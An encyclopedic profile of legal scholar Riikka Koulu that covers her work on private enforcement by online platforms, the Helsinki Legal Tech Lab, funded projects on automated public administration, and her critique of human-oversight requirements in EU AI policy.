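# Riikka Koulu: A Career in Law, Automation and Artificial Intelligence

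## Legal training and the doctorate on privately enforced decisions

Riikka Koulu is a Finnish legal scholar at the University of Helsinki who studies what happens to legal decisions when technology partly takes over making or enforcing them. Koulu trained as a lawyer, wrote a doctorate on how people settle disputes, and is now an associate professor working on the social and legal implications of artificial intelligence. The work matters because most of the guarantees people expect from law, such as a hearing, reasons and an appeal, developed around courts and public offices. An online marketplace that settles a dispute between a buyer and a seller owes them few of those guarantees, even though its decision can cost one of them money just as a court judgment can.

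Koulu's original field is procedural law, the rules on how people bring a dispute or claim, how a court or other body hears and decides it, and how the decision is enforced. Enforcement means making a party comply with a decision, by force if necessary. In an ordinary debt case, a public official does this, for instance by taking part of the debtor's salary. In private enforcement, a company or a technical system does it without a court or public authority. Private enforcement often accompanies online dispute resolution (ODR), which settles disputes through online procedures that are often partly automated and usually run by private bodies.

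Three broader terms recur in Koulu's career. Legal tech is software that does or supports legal work in law firms, courts or private services. According to Koulu's *Law, Technology and Dispute Resolution* (2019), the name became common around 2015. Automated decision-making, which Koulu also calls algorithmic decision-making, is the use of software to make or prepare a decision about a person. Socio-legal research, the label Koulu now uses, is the study of how law works in society, with the methods of the social sciences as well as legal analysis. Koulu's doctorate predates the turn to socio-legal research and is a work of theory.

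### From court training to the doctorate

The author note in the 2019 book lists Koulu's qualification as "LL.D. trained on the bench". LL.D. stands for Doctor of Laws, and "trained on the bench" is the usual English translation of *varatuomari*, a Finnish title that law graduates earn through a year of practical training in the courts, where they prepare cases and decide some of the simpler ones.

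In 2010 Koulu published a book in Finnish on videoconferencing in cross-border trials, and in 2013 an article on whether new technology was dissolving the distinction between court litigation and alternative dispute resolution (ADR), which covers out-of-court methods such as mediation and arbitration. The outline of the doctorate was in place by March 2015. In a talk at the Université de Montréal, Koulu (2015), in *Dispute Resolution & Technology*, named three traditional grounds for using force to settle disputes (the sovereignty of the state, the agreement of the parties, and access to justice) and asked whether they still worked once online dispute resolution (ODR) services could enforce their own decisions. A speaker profile, *Riikka Koulu*, announced the public defence of the dissertation for 23 September 2016, and the University of Helsinki dates the degree to 17 November 2016.

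In the dissertation *Dispute resolution and technology*, Koulu (2016) used private enforcement as a test case for the larger question of what makes it acceptable to force anyone to obey the outcome of a dispute. The 2019 Routledge book, subtitled *Privatisation of Coercion*, pursues the same theme. Koulu saw a gap in the existing research. Most writing on online dispute resolution (ODR) consisted of journal articles built around case examples, early books tended to advocate the new services, and enforcement received little attention. Procedural lawyers seldom asked why enforcement was legitimate, because the obvious answer seemed to be that the state does it.

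### How a platform comes to enforce its own decisions

That obvious answer rests on the state's monopoly on violence, the principle that only the state may use force or permit others to use it. Private dispute resolution had long been compatible with this principle because it relied on the courts for enforcement. In arbitration, for example, the parties agree that a private tribunal will decide their case, but if the loser refuses to pay, the winner must ask a court to recognise the award. The New York Convention of 1958, which had 159 parties when Koulu wrote, obliges national courts to do so but lets them refuse on a short list of grounds, including conflict with the country's public policy. A judge can therefore examine how the tribunal worked before any official seizes the loser's property. Koulu calls this the "traditional ideal model" and says it allowed the law to accommodate the ADR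 movement of the 1980s without any deep rethinking.

Technology can remove the winner's need for a court to enforce a private decision. A marketplace that controls the flow of payments can decide a dispute and then move the money itself. Koulu's main real-life example is eBay, which is often said to settle about 60 million disputes a year. Under its user agreement of November 2017, sellers allowed eBay to make the final decision on a refund and to ask the payment company PayPal to take the amount from their accounts. If that failed, eBay could use collection agencies. Around 2014, eBay had begun to call the scheme a Money Back Guarantee, a name Koulu thinks plays down its coercion. Koulu describes PayPal as an eBay subsidiary, but the two companies had separated in 2015, so by 2017 eBay's power to have money taken from sellers' accounts came from contract terms rather than ownership.

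ICANN, the private organisation that manages the internet's domain-name system, has a similar power over web addresses. It carries out the ruling of an approved panel unless it learns within ten days that someone has started court proceedings. Koulu distinguishes such direct enforcement from softer pressure, such as bad reviews or the loss of a trust mark, which may improve a seller's future conduct but does not refund a buyer who has already lost money.

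National law still applies to these companies and regulates the contracts they may offer, but it does not assign a judge to examine individual decisions before the money is transferred. In Koulu's view, the lack of this check distinguishes private enforcement from older forms of private justice and raises the question of who may coerce whom, and on what grounds.

### Three disputes side by side

The book introduces the problem through seven invented disputes with a shared cast, and three of them show its range. In one, Violetta, an artist in Helsinki, buys a used amplifier from Bob's company in Berlin and refuses to pay the €1,000 price because of a scratch. Bob sues in Helsinki. The court finds that the scratch is too small to affect the price and orders Violetta to pay in full, with interest. In another, Bob orders wires from an American company through a sales platform, expecting black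 ones, but receives pink ones. The platform compares his photographs with the listing and refunds the wires and the shipping.

The remaining case involves a smart contract, a program that carries out the terms of a deal automatically. It runs on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger that no single party controls. Alex, a music enthusiast in Britain, wants to buy a new piece by Violetta. Alex writes the program and transfers the money to it, and the program pays Violetta once it verifies that the piece has reached Alex's computer.

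| Dispute or deal | Who decides | Who enforces | Who checks fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifier debt | The district court in Helsinki | Finnish enforcement authorities, from Violetta's salary | The court, under national procedural law, with a right of appeal |
| Platform refund | The sales platform | The same platform, from the seller's account | No public body before the money moves |
| Smart contract | Nobody at the time: the parties fix the condition in advance | The program | Nobody before payment |

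The court is slow and expensive for Bob. He may wait years for his €1,000 and has to litigate abroad, perhaps with a lawyer, and Koulu accepts that in reality he might give up. The platform settles his complaint about the wires quickly and cheaply. The benefit to the American seller is less clear, because the company that runs the market also judges the case and collects the money, under an agreement the seller had to accept to trade there.

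The smart contract example fits the argument less well. Koulu concedes that it contains no dispute and no enforcement "as such", and classes it as conflict prevention. But the contract prevents only the conflicts its author foresaw. A program that checks for a completed download cannot handle a complaint like the one about the scratch, and it would release Alex's money even if the file held the wrong piece of music.

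These thought experiments clarify how each arrangement works, but they cannot show how often platforms decide wrongly or whether their users are worse off than people who never reach a court.

### Is private enforcement new, and is it more than contract?

Early in the book, Koulu addresses the objection that merchants, guilds and criminals enforced their own rules long before the internet. Her examples include the market courts of medieval Europe, the trading companies that ruled colonies, the Sicilian Mafia, and the diamond and cotton trades. The American legal scholar Lisa Bernstein showed that those two trades built private legal systems with their own tribunals, which their members considered better than the public courts.

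Koulu replies that the new forms differ because they operate inside the state's own territory and are becoming the normal remedy for small disputes, and sometimes the only one. A diamond dealer who cheats loses standing in a close community where news travels fast. Buyers and sellers on a platform, by contrast, are mostly strangers, and many are consumers. They trust the platform company, which controls the information and sets terms that they can accept or refuse but rarely negotiate.

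The reply is persuasive on scale but weaker on principle. Koulu concedes in a note that members of the old trades may also have had little freedom of choice, although they helped shape the customs that bound them. Koulu also calls the state's monopoly a doctrine that never matched historical reality. If it was always partly a fiction, private enforcement cannot have destroyed it. Koulu blames the combination of online trade, which has produced a mass of disputes too small for any court, and technology, which has removed the judge's check before enforcement. The "crisis" is therefore more in lawyers' explanations than in daily life, and Koulu describes private enforcement as still a relatively small phenomenon.

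Contract lawyers object that the seller agreed to the platform's terms, so a refund merely carries out the contract, and that competition will punish a marketplace with an unfair procedure. Koulu accepts that the contractual view is possible but thinks it leaves out too much. Taking money from an unwilling party is a use of force, regardless of how the user agreement is worded. Agreement also means little when no affordable public remedy exists, and a right to challenge the platform under the contract law of its home country doesn't help people who cannot afford to sue there. The American law professor Elizabeth Thornburg, whose study of privatised procedures Koulu cites, points out that privatisation does not automatically harm either side but tends to give one of them a procedural advantage.

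### Sovereignty, consent and access to justice

Koulu examines the three traditional justifications using concepts from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described modern society as a set of separate systems of communication, each with its own basic distinction. The distinction is between legal and illegal in law, payment and non-payment in the economy, and power and opposition in politics. In this theory, law's function is to keep expectations valid even when someone disappoints them. A debt, for example, remains a debt after the debtor has refused to pay. The same event can also have different meanings in two systems, as when a sale is an obligation in law and a payment in the economy. Luhmann called such a link structural coupling.

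Koulu extends this concept from concrete things, such as a contract or a written constitution, to abstract ideas, and argues that these links justify law's use of force. Sovereignty connects law with politics, and consent connects it with the economy. The practical difficulties Koulu then finds in each justification matter even to readers who don't find Luhmann's theory useful.

By default, judging disputes and enforcing decisions belong to the sovereign state. In the social contract theories of Thomas Hobbes and John Locke, people give up private force in return for protection, so a state that forbids them to use force themselves must offer a working alternative. This is difficult in online trade, because the disputes cross borders while the state's power to judge and enforce does not, and they rarely justify the cost of a lawsuit.

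States could in theory close the gap by treaty, as they did for arbitration. UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, began drafting common rules for ODR in 2010. The delegations split over whether a consumer can agree to binding arbitration before a dispute exists, which the United States accepts and EU countries generally do not. In 2012 they tried to compromise with two sets of rules, but they could not agree on who would keep the list of which countries fell under each set, and they dropped the idea in 2014. The work ended in 2016 with non-binding technical notes.

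The EU built a system of its own, an online platform that passed consumers' complaints on to national dispute bodies. Koulu, writing while it was still running, counted about 46,000 complaints since February 2016 and found this surprisingly few for a market of 500 million consumers. The EU closed the platform in July 2025. The closure removes one of the few public alternatives discussed in the book and, if anything, strengthens Koulu's doubts about state-led dispute resolution.

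Koulu considers whether a broader idea of sovereignty could cover private enforcement by treating it as a power that states have delegated to platforms. She argues that private enforcement results more from states' inaction than from any conscious transfer of power. Moving online dispute resolution into the public courts would help with domestic disputes, but it would not solve the cross-border problem, and platforms could still bypass the courts. Koulu concludes that sovereignty alone is not enough, although states keep a legitimate interest in predictable and equal justice.

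Consent has the opposite weakness, because it can justify almost anything. Under contract law, a platform refund is just the last step of a deal and raises no problem. Contract law does protect weaker parties, for instance by letting a court set aside an unfair term, but only if they can afford to go to court. Private enforcement flourishes where people can't. Koulu argues that consent becomes a fiction when people have no alternative. This is the book's strongest argument, because it undermines the platforms' best defence, that users agreed. As a service becomes harder to do without, a user's click on "agree" becomes weaker evidence of consent.

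Access to justice would justify the use of force by the fairness of the procedure, whoever runs it. The European Court of Human Rights has set out in detail what fairness requires. In *K.S. v Finland*, a dismissed tax inspector appealed against the refusal of unemployment benefit, and the Insurance Court obtained opinions on the appeal without showing them to him. Finland argued that the opinions contained nothing new, but the European Court found a violation because the applicant should have been able to judge whether they called for a reply. In *Hornsby v Greece*, it held that carrying out a judgment is part of a fair trial.

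Koulu finds that standards like these are not a sufficient justification on their own, though they seem well suited to testing a platform. Fairness in this sense is worked out case by case and gives no general permission to use force. Its authority also comes from the state, since states concluded the human rights treaty, and the treaty refers to a tribunal "established by law", which hardly describes a platform's complaints department.

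### What could take their place

Koulu finds all three inadequate and turns to the remaining options. A ban on private enforcement would be almost impossible to enforce and would take away a remedy people need. Fully digital public courts, backed by an international convention, would restore the old model, but Koulu thinks they are unlikely because of the public spending involved and the failure at UNCITRAL. Private enforcement is also not acceptable merely because it exists.

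A fourth possible justification comes from technology. Some blockchain supporters hold that "code is law", a phrase borrowed from the American law professor Lawrence Lessig. They argue that if a program makes a breach impossible, nobody needs a court, a state or a trusted company as an intermediary. Koulu treats this as a possible new link between law and technology and finds it intriguing because it needs no central authority, but adds that its value as a justification remains to be evaluated. An earlier chapter gives a reason for caution, citing Lessig's point that people can rewrite code. The rules in code are therefore somebody's choices, and they need defending as much as a platform's terms do.

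Koulu wants lawyers to decide openly whether private coercion is acceptable and whether it needs closer regulation. Any standards should involve everyone with a stake in them, since states have failed to agree on their own. The dissertation concludes that private enforcement is a "new grey area of conflict management". The description of the 2019 book adds the word "dangerous" and calls for transparency and public debate about the ethics of these technologies.

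## The Legal Tech Lab, research projects and academic posts

The Faculty of Law at the University of Helsinki set up its Legal Tech Lab in November 2016, the same month Koulu received a doctorate. Koulu became its director and still leads it. Koulu's dissertation was about private platforms, but the Lab studies the digitalisation of the whole legal system, including law firms, courts and public offices. Most of Koulu's later research has been part of the Lab's work.

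The idea for the Legal Tech Lab came from Kimmo Nuotio, then dean of the faculty. The Helsinki law firm Dittmar & Indrenius, which supported the project, recounts in its article *Legal Tech Lab* (2017) that Nuotio had noticed his students' growing interest in technology. He also knew that academic lawyers had a reputation for being slow to act on new ideas. After visiting Startup Sauna, a startup programme supported by Aalto University, he decided to start a pilot project and chose Koulu, then a research fellow, to run it. Her first team had five other members, at least three of them students.

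### The 2017 report and its agenda

The Lab held its launch on 15 February 2017. Members of its new advisory board met there in working groups to discuss what the Lab should aim for, whom it should serve, and what it should study and do. Koulu and two students, Lila Kallio and Jenni Hakkarainen, turned these discussions into the Lab's first research report, *Law and Digitalization* (2017), which came out on 8 June, the day before the Lab's first conference.

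The board's 26 members included academics, officials from two ministries, seven people from law firms, and staff from software and games companies, a bank and the public broadcaster. Koulu and colleagues describe their material as "crowdsourced" from this group, but they don't say how many working groups there were or who held which opinions. No court, consumer organisation or legal aid office had a seat, even though the report names ordinary users of the legal system as the Lab's most important audience. The report is a useful record of what Finnish specialists wanted from the Lab in early 2017, but much weaker evidence of what people experience when they have a legal problem.

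The main complaint was a lack of impartial information. Koulu and colleagues distinguish digitisation, which turns a document into digital form, from digitalisation, which changes how a whole system works. A court that scans its paper files has digitised them, but its judges and clerks may go on working as before. The report warns that the legal system could repeat its old methods on new equipment, and says that lawyers, officials and companies had no neutral place to discuss the alternatives. It also claims that no academic body in Finland focused on the digitalisation of law, though a footnote mentions the Institute for Law and Informatics at the University of Lapland, which in the Lab's view approached technology from informatics.

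Other problems were more practical. The courts had been through severe budget cuts, and the public sector had a poor record of buying software. Most lawyers still relied on word processors, partly because few companies will build specialised tools for a language with as few speakers as Finnish. There were only a handful of legal tech start-ups. The report also mentions several unnamed studies in which people who represented themselves in legal matters often found the experience ineffective or even traumatic.

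Koulu and colleagues recommended that the Lab first define legal digitalisation and then establish good practice, as well as build tools that help people navigate the legal system. They proposed an open collection of legal data and programs that could help someone diagnose a legal problem or file a claim. Students would get a national web course and a "thesis bank" to match them with organisations that needed research. Practising lawyers would get webinars, though students' needs would come first if the two conflicted. For public authorities, the Lab would carry out commissioned studies and advise on policy. The Lab also planned an empirical study of the problems people meet in the legal system, which would have filled the report's largest gap.

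The report only partly addresses a conflict in the Lab's agenda. Koulu and colleagues wanted the Lab to be neutral and to "by no means cater to the needs of individual stakeholders". They also wanted a "relatively aggressive and vocal brand" and proposed coaching start-ups and helping them raise money. A research group that helps a company find investors is in an awkward position if it later has to judge whether the company's product harms access to justice. Dittmar & Indrenius, which sponsored the June conference, also had a lawyer on the advisory board. None of this shows that anyone influenced the research, and the report says that academic content must follow the university's standards. Some of the working groups worried that so many roles would spread the Lab's resources too thinly.

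Some of the report's optimism has dated. It repeats an estimate by the accounting firm Deloitte that law firms that failed to prepare for the new technology would be unsustainable after 2020, but there was no general collapse of traditional firms that year. It also cites DoNotPay, a chatbot that helped drivers contest parking tickets, as an example of promising automation. The US Federal Trade Commission later took action against the company behind the chatbot for advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer, and finalised its order in 2025.

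Koulu and colleagues caution that technology does not automatically make a legal process more efficient or give marginalised people a voice. They also say that automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily, needs research. This problem became more important to Koulu's work than the plans for start-ups.

### From "in-house start-up" to research centre

In 2017 Koulu and colleagues called the Lab the law faculty's "in-house start-up". The Lab planned to hold Hack the Law in October that year. This was a hackathon, a short event where teams develop software or other solutions to a set problem. *Hack the Law*, an article from the Finnish legal services company Fondia, describes the event as one of the first hackathons in Finland on legal issues.

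In February 2023 the Lab held a research seminar called Law, Tech and Theory. According to COHUBICOL's *Diver presented on 'Legal Technologies and the Effect on Legal Effect'*, the invited speaker Laurence Diver discussed how technology affects the creation of legal institutional facts, which exist only because the law recognises them, such as a marriage or a company. If software takes over a step that used to create such a fact, lawyers need to know whether the legal effect still follows. This is close to the question in Koulu's doctorate of what remains of legal enforcement once a program carries it out.

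The University of Helsinki Legal Tech Lab divides its research into five overlapping areas:

- the theory and methods needed to study legal digitalisation
- algorithmic fairness, and how to build legal protection into software
- the law on owning, protecting and accessing information
- changes in legal institutions and professions
- access to justice and governance in digital settings

The Lab made algorithmic fairness its core theme for 2018 to 2021. Its researchers point out that deleting a sensitive characteristic from the data doesn't necessarily stop a program from discriminating. For example, if an authority removes ethnic origin from its records but keeps postcodes, the program can still treat people of one origin differently when they live mostly in certain districts. Bias also has a formal meaning in computer science that differs from its meanings in law and social research, so a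 program can pass a technical test and still be unfair by a court's standards. In describing its research, the Lab also warns against using digitalisation as a "facade of legitimacy for cost-driven legal reform", which is sharper in tone than the 2017 agenda.

Between 2019 and 2024, researchers at the University of Helsinki Legal Tech Lab worked on the limits of algorithmic transparency, the boundary between public and private, and liability for damage caused by AI in the EU. Another project, from 2021 to 2024, examined the long-term human rights risks of smart city technologies.

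Suvi Sankari, an adjunct professor of European law, is the Lab's research coordinator and runs its research projects day to day. The Lab belongs to an international network of internet research centres that includes Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which the 2017 report named as a model.

Teaching has also moved towards the research themes, and Helsinki law students can now write a master's thesis in AI law. Koulu and Sankari supervised Laamanen's (2024) *Käsitys ihmisen ja järjestelmän vuorovaikutuksesta tekoälysäädöksessä*, which examined how the EU's AI Act presents the interaction between people and systems. A researcher named Laamanen, apparently the same person, also took part in Koulu's largest Finnish project, so the Lab seems to have acted on its early promise to involve students in research.

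### Academic posts since the doctorate

Koulu was a postdoctoral researcher when the Lab's first report appeared in 2017, and then became assistant professor of law and digitalisation at Helsinki. The position was tenure-track, meaning it could lead to a permanent professorship, according to the bookseller Abbey's author note for the 2019 book. AJCACT, a Montréal-based research partnership on technology in the justice system, listed Koulu as an assistant professor in the Faculty of Law in March 2020. Koulu is connected with its subprojects on decision tools for lawyers and judges and on the ethics of AI.

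Koulu's title later changed to assistant professor of the social and legal implications of AI, probably in the early 2020s. In February 2023 Koulu became associate professor in the same field, in a post shared between the faculties of Law and Social Sciences. Some of the Lab's pages still list the older title, but Koulu's profile on the University of Helsinki research portal, updated since the start of 2025, lists the newer one.

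The joint post fits a change in Koulu's method. The dissertation was theoretical, but Koulu now combines legal analysis with empirical research, mostly in public law, which governs the relationship between people and the state.

Koulu has also been a docent in the digitalisation of law at the University of Lapland since 2020. In Finland, a docent is an established scholar whom a university recognises as qualified to teach and supervise independently, usually without a salaried post there.

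Koulu became a visiting researcher at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin in 2019, studying algorithmic fairness and how private platforms handle conflicts. The Helsinki portal shows the affiliation as current, but HIIG lists her as a former associated researcher. After the visit, she continued to work with Jörg Pohle, who co-headed the programme there. They published a working paper on design patterns in law with a third author in 2021, organised a workshop in Berlin in June 2022 and published a journal article in 2024.

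In programming, a design pattern is a reusable solution to a recurring problem. Law has comparable solutions. The right to be heard, for example, addresses the risk that a decision-maker knows only one side of the story. Koulu and Pohle propose patterns as a way to translate between the two fields. A shared vocabulary could help a lawyer explain to a programmer what a system has to do, although a legal rule often leaves room for judgement that a fixed solution would remove.

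In 2025 Koulu was also an academic visitor at the University of Oxford.

### Funded projects

Koulu's main Finnish project was DARE (Digital Administration Redesigned for Everyone), which the Academy of Finland, now the Research Council of Finland, funded. The University of Helsinki's project description, *DARE*, notes that people who deal with a public authority now often meet a web page or a chatbot instead of an official, and that the choices designers make in these interfaces can put some users at a disadvantage. The team wanted to find out whether the interfaces comply with the law and what should change if they don't. It also aimed to establish legal interface design as a field of research.

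The University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers*, an article about the Lab's work, gives the example of students who need help applying for financial aid. They now go to the website of Kela, the Finnish social insurance institution, instead of one of its offices. Koulu argues that lawyers should treat the design of such a site as a legal matter because it directly affects how people exercise their rights. For instance, if the form has no space for an unusual circumstance, the applicant may never get to mention a fact that would have changed the decision.

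This is a persuasive reason to study interfaces, but it is harder to say when an interface breaks the law, because duties such as good administration are broad and a designer needs specific instructions. DARE used methods from law, the social sciences and computer science, and one of its researchers, Terhi Esko, has a background in sociology.

The Automated Administration, or ADM-GOV, was a four-year programme on AI and automated decisions in the public sectors of Sweden and Finland. Stefan Larsson, a socio-legal scholar at Lund University, led it, with Koulu as co-principal investigator. The other partners were Uppsala and Södertörn universities. Lund University's *The Automated Administration* sets out two questions: which automated practices authorities are developing, and how to govern them better. The researchers planned to interview public officials in depth, survey citizens, and analyse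 guidelines and legislation.

The Swedish Tax Agency, the Swedish Public Employment Service and Finland's Chancellor of Justice, who oversees the legality of the government's actions, were project partners. Such partners can give researchers access to systems that outsiders rarely see. But two of them are the kind of authority whose practices the programme examined, so the surveys of citizens are an important counterweight.

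The University of Helsinki also lists a project managed by Koulu and funded with private foundation money that came through Lund. It may be Helsinki's share of ADM-GOV, since Sankari worked on both and the dates largely overlap. Koulu's newest grant comes from the Strategic Research Council, a Finnish public funder of research on major problems facing society.

| Project | Koulu's role | Funder or lead institution | Dates | Status in December 2026 |
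|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARE | Project manager | Research Council of Finland | September 2021 to June 2026 | Ended |
| ADM-GOV | Co-principal investigator | Lund University (lead) | April 2022 to March 2026 at Helsinki; August 2022 to July 2026 at Lund | Ended |
| Project with funding through Lund | Project manager | Private foundation | November 2022 to August 2026 | Ended |
| Strategic Research Council project | Project manager | Strategic Research Council | October 2025 to September 2028 | Running |

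## Two articles on human oversight in EU AI policy

In 2020 Koulu published two articles on human oversight, a safeguard that EU policymakers had begun to rely on for artificial intelligence. It requires that a person be able to monitor, review, change or stop what an automated system does. Koulu's doctorate had examined what justifies private enforcement, and the articles examine whether a person's involvement can justify a decision that a machine largely made.

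The EU's definitions date from April 2019, when an expert group that the European Commission had set up published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group distinguished three forms of oversight:

- Human in the loop: a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. The experts added that this is often neither possible nor desirable.
- Human on the loop: a person can intervene during the system's design and monitors it in operation.
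- Human in command: a person oversees the system's overall activity, including its effects on society, and decides when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all.

An official who approves each benefit decision is in the loop. A supervisor who watches for errors across thousands of decisions is on the loop, and an agency head who can withdraw the system is in command.

Both articles also depend on the idea of discretion, the freedom the law leaves a judge or official to fit a decision to the case. A rule that allows late applications "for a good reason" leaves an official some discretion, because he or she has to judge whether a week in hospital counts, while a rule that bars every application after 31 March leaves none.

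### Working back from the solution

The first article, *Human Control over Automation* (Koulu, 2020), uses a method from the Australian political scientist Carol Bacchi. Policy documents usually describe a problem and then offer a solution. Bacchi starts from the solution and asks what problem it assumes. If a government responds to unemployment with training courses, for example, it implies that the unemployed lack skills, not that there are too few jobs. The analyst then looks for what the documents leave out, and finally examines her own assumptions in the same way.

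Koulu applied this to the Commission's AI strategy of spring 2018, the 2019 guidelines, and a Commission communication of April 2019 that repeated the experts' advice on oversight almost word for word. The stated problem is mostly that people who distrust AI won't use it, so Europe will miss the economic benefits. The guidelines also cite a threat to human autonomy.

Koulu found that the emphasis on human oversight also assumes that the danger comes from the technology itself and that an alert person can contain it. AI systems are the active subjects of many sentences in these documents, while the developers who build them and the organisations that adopt them hardly appear. The strategy handles legal concerns through fields such as product liability and data protection, but leaves out competition law and administrative law, which could be used against powerful companies and careless authorities.

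The omission of whole fields of law is a real finding, but the argument from grammar is weaker. Engineers routinely write that a system analyses data while knowing that people built it. Designers are also less absent than Koulu suggests, since under the guidelines a human on the loop can intervene during design. Koulu admits assuming that oversight mainly concerns operators.

### What researchers already knew about human supervisors

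Koulu's more serious criticism is that the policy overlooked decades of research on people who supervise machines. Early work tried to divide tasks between people and machines. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that included a list of 11 statements about what each does better. The list credited people with judgement, improvisation and long-term memory, and machines with speed, power and computation, which suggests a neat division of work between them.

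In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge showed why this arrangement tends to fail. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, usually monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. Automating the easy part of a job can make the rest harder, because people are bad at watching a machine that rarely goes wrong and lose the practice they would need in an emergency.

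The American researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which the person nearest a machine takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Investigators attributed both to human error, although system design and the interaction between people and machines had also contributed.

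Koulu concludes from this research that humans have little scope for effective control in practice, and that EU policy had gone back to Fitts's division between human and machine. The three documents did not discuss whether overseers could do the job, what should make them step in, or what expertise they needed. The guidelines did include a checklist for organisations to identify the overseer and the moments and tools for intervention, but identifying these does not show that intervention works.

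Koulu suggests that oversight remained attractive because law has traditionally attributed decisions to people, so human involvement makes decisions seem legitimate. It is also easier to introduce than a public argument about who gains power from automation, since lawmakers can create a right to human involvement and developers can add a button. Koulu wanted the criticism heard early because, once oversight is a legal requirement, lawyers can dispute how to apply it but have little room to ask whether it works.

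Most of this evidence comes from cockpits and control rooms, where an operator may have seconds to react. Koulu does not show that the results also apply to officials deciding cases from a file, who work under different conditions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) supplied much of the missing evidence about officials. London police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. In several parts of the United States, judges often overrode a program's advice to release defendants before trial, and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Oversight worked better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of their program's errors.

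### Discretion, being heard and the logged click

The second article, published in December 2020, moves from the supervisor's abilities to what a legal decision needs from a person. By then the Commission had published a White Paper on AI with four examples of oversight. An official might approve a decision before it takes effect, review it afterwards, or stop the system while it is running. Designers might also build in limits, such as having a driverless car hand control to the driver in certain conditions.

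EU law already contained a related safeguard in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects. The article makes broad exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, made with the person's explicit consent, or authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards. The EU's data protection authorities have advised that human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is more than a token gesture and the person involved has the authority and competence to change the decision.

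Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, argues that even this leaves open what the person is supposed to contribute. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A fair legal decision depends on someone who can fit the law to the case and who hears the people affected.
2. Automation moves discretion from that official or judge to the people who design the system.
3. Officials who merely supervise the system are poor at catching its mistakes.
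4. Computer records can prove that an official took part, but not that the official judged anything.
5. An authority can therefore comply with a rule on human oversight and still lose what made its decisions fair.

Koulu sees a tension in discretion that law has never removed. Discretion can be arbitrary, so the law requires reasons and holds decision-makers responsible. It also lets a judge respond to circumstances that no legislator foresaw, so the law protects judges' independence. Being heard is partly a subjective experience. Koulu cites the social psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, who found that people care about the chance to speak their mind. Written reasons alone may not give them that chance, but reasons that respond to what someone said are the best evidence that the decision-maker listened.

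Automation moves discretion "upstream" because someone has to decide in advance which facts count and what follows from them, and a local official can't change those settings for one applicant. Koulu supports this claim with the American researcher Kenneth Laudon's 1974 study of computers in public administration. Laudon found that when an outside central authority set the aims of a new system, it tended to seek savings, central control and surveillance of staff, while organisations that set their own aims were more interested in improving their work.

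The White Paper's example of a rejected social security application is a good test of the argument. Suppose Anna applies for housing benefit. A program calculates that her income for the last three months is above the limit and proposes a refusal. Some of that income was back pay for work she did a year earlier. An official must approve the refusal before it takes effect, but has eighty other cases that day and clicks "confirm" eleven seconds after opening the file.

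The log now contains a name, a time and an approval, so the authority has formally complied. But whoever specified the program made the choices that decided the case, which were to look at three months and to treat back pay as ordinary income. The official may have had the power to make an exception but had no chance to notice that Anna needed one, and nobody asked Anna about the money.

Now suppose that the official reads the application before seeing the program's proposal, has twenty minutes, can call Anna, and must explain in the decision how the back pay affected the result. If the official still refuses the application, the log will contain the same approval of the program's proposal. Other evidence, such as the reasons given or the time spent, is needed to tell whether the official exercised judgement or just clicked to approve.

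The example also shows the argument's limits, since the quick click would not have harmed Anna if she had earned five times the limit. Koulu accepts that many routine decisions need no discretion, and that officials had to follow detailed instructions long before computers. A tired official can also sign a colleague's draft without reading it. The argument therefore applies mainly to unusual cases, but an official can't identify those without looking at the file.

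Anna might reply that her refusal was in substance fully automated. The EU Court of Justice gave that argument some support in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, which concerned a German agency that calculates people's creditworthiness for lenders. The Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, read the judgment as requiring human involvement that is significant and can influence the outcome. But Anna would still have to find out what happened in those eleven seconds, and national law might allow the authority to automate the decision fully.

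### Can oversight be made to work?

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that overseers are unreliable and wants to design institutions that allow for this. Democracies already do so with politicians by holding regular elections, dividing powers and letting courts review decisions, because they expect some officeholders to fail.

Laux separates people who can influence a decision as it is made, such as the official in Anna's case, from people who can only correct it later, such as auditors and appeal bodies. Members of either group may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. Laux proposes six principles to deal with this:

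- Justification: the authority explains why it uses the system and, ideally, tests whether its overseers can do their job.
- Periodical mandates: auditors rotate, so that they don't become dependent on one client.
- Collective decisions: several people decide together, so that one person's bias or bad motive matters less.
- Limited competence of institutions: no oversight body gathers too much power, and such bodies check one another.
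- Justiciability and accountability: people can appeal or go to court when oversight fails.
- Transparency: the authority discloses whether human involvement is real and how well it performs.

Laux's proposal partly answers Koulu's worry about the click, because the authority would have to publish evidence of how its officials perform, and Anna could appeal to someone outside the original process. But the proposal is theoretical, and Laux acknowledges its trade-offs. Rotation may cause auditors to lose expertise, and groups sometimes amplify errors instead of correcting them. Testing whether overseers protect fundamental rights is also hard when people disagree about what a fair outcome is.

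The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a more practical approach. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as "meaningful" if active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" if it has a tangible positive impact on outcomes. Merely clicking to approve a decision meets neither definition.

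One of the paper's examples resembles Anna's case. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used a program that sorted jobseekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers could override the result, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016–2019), staff formally checked automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

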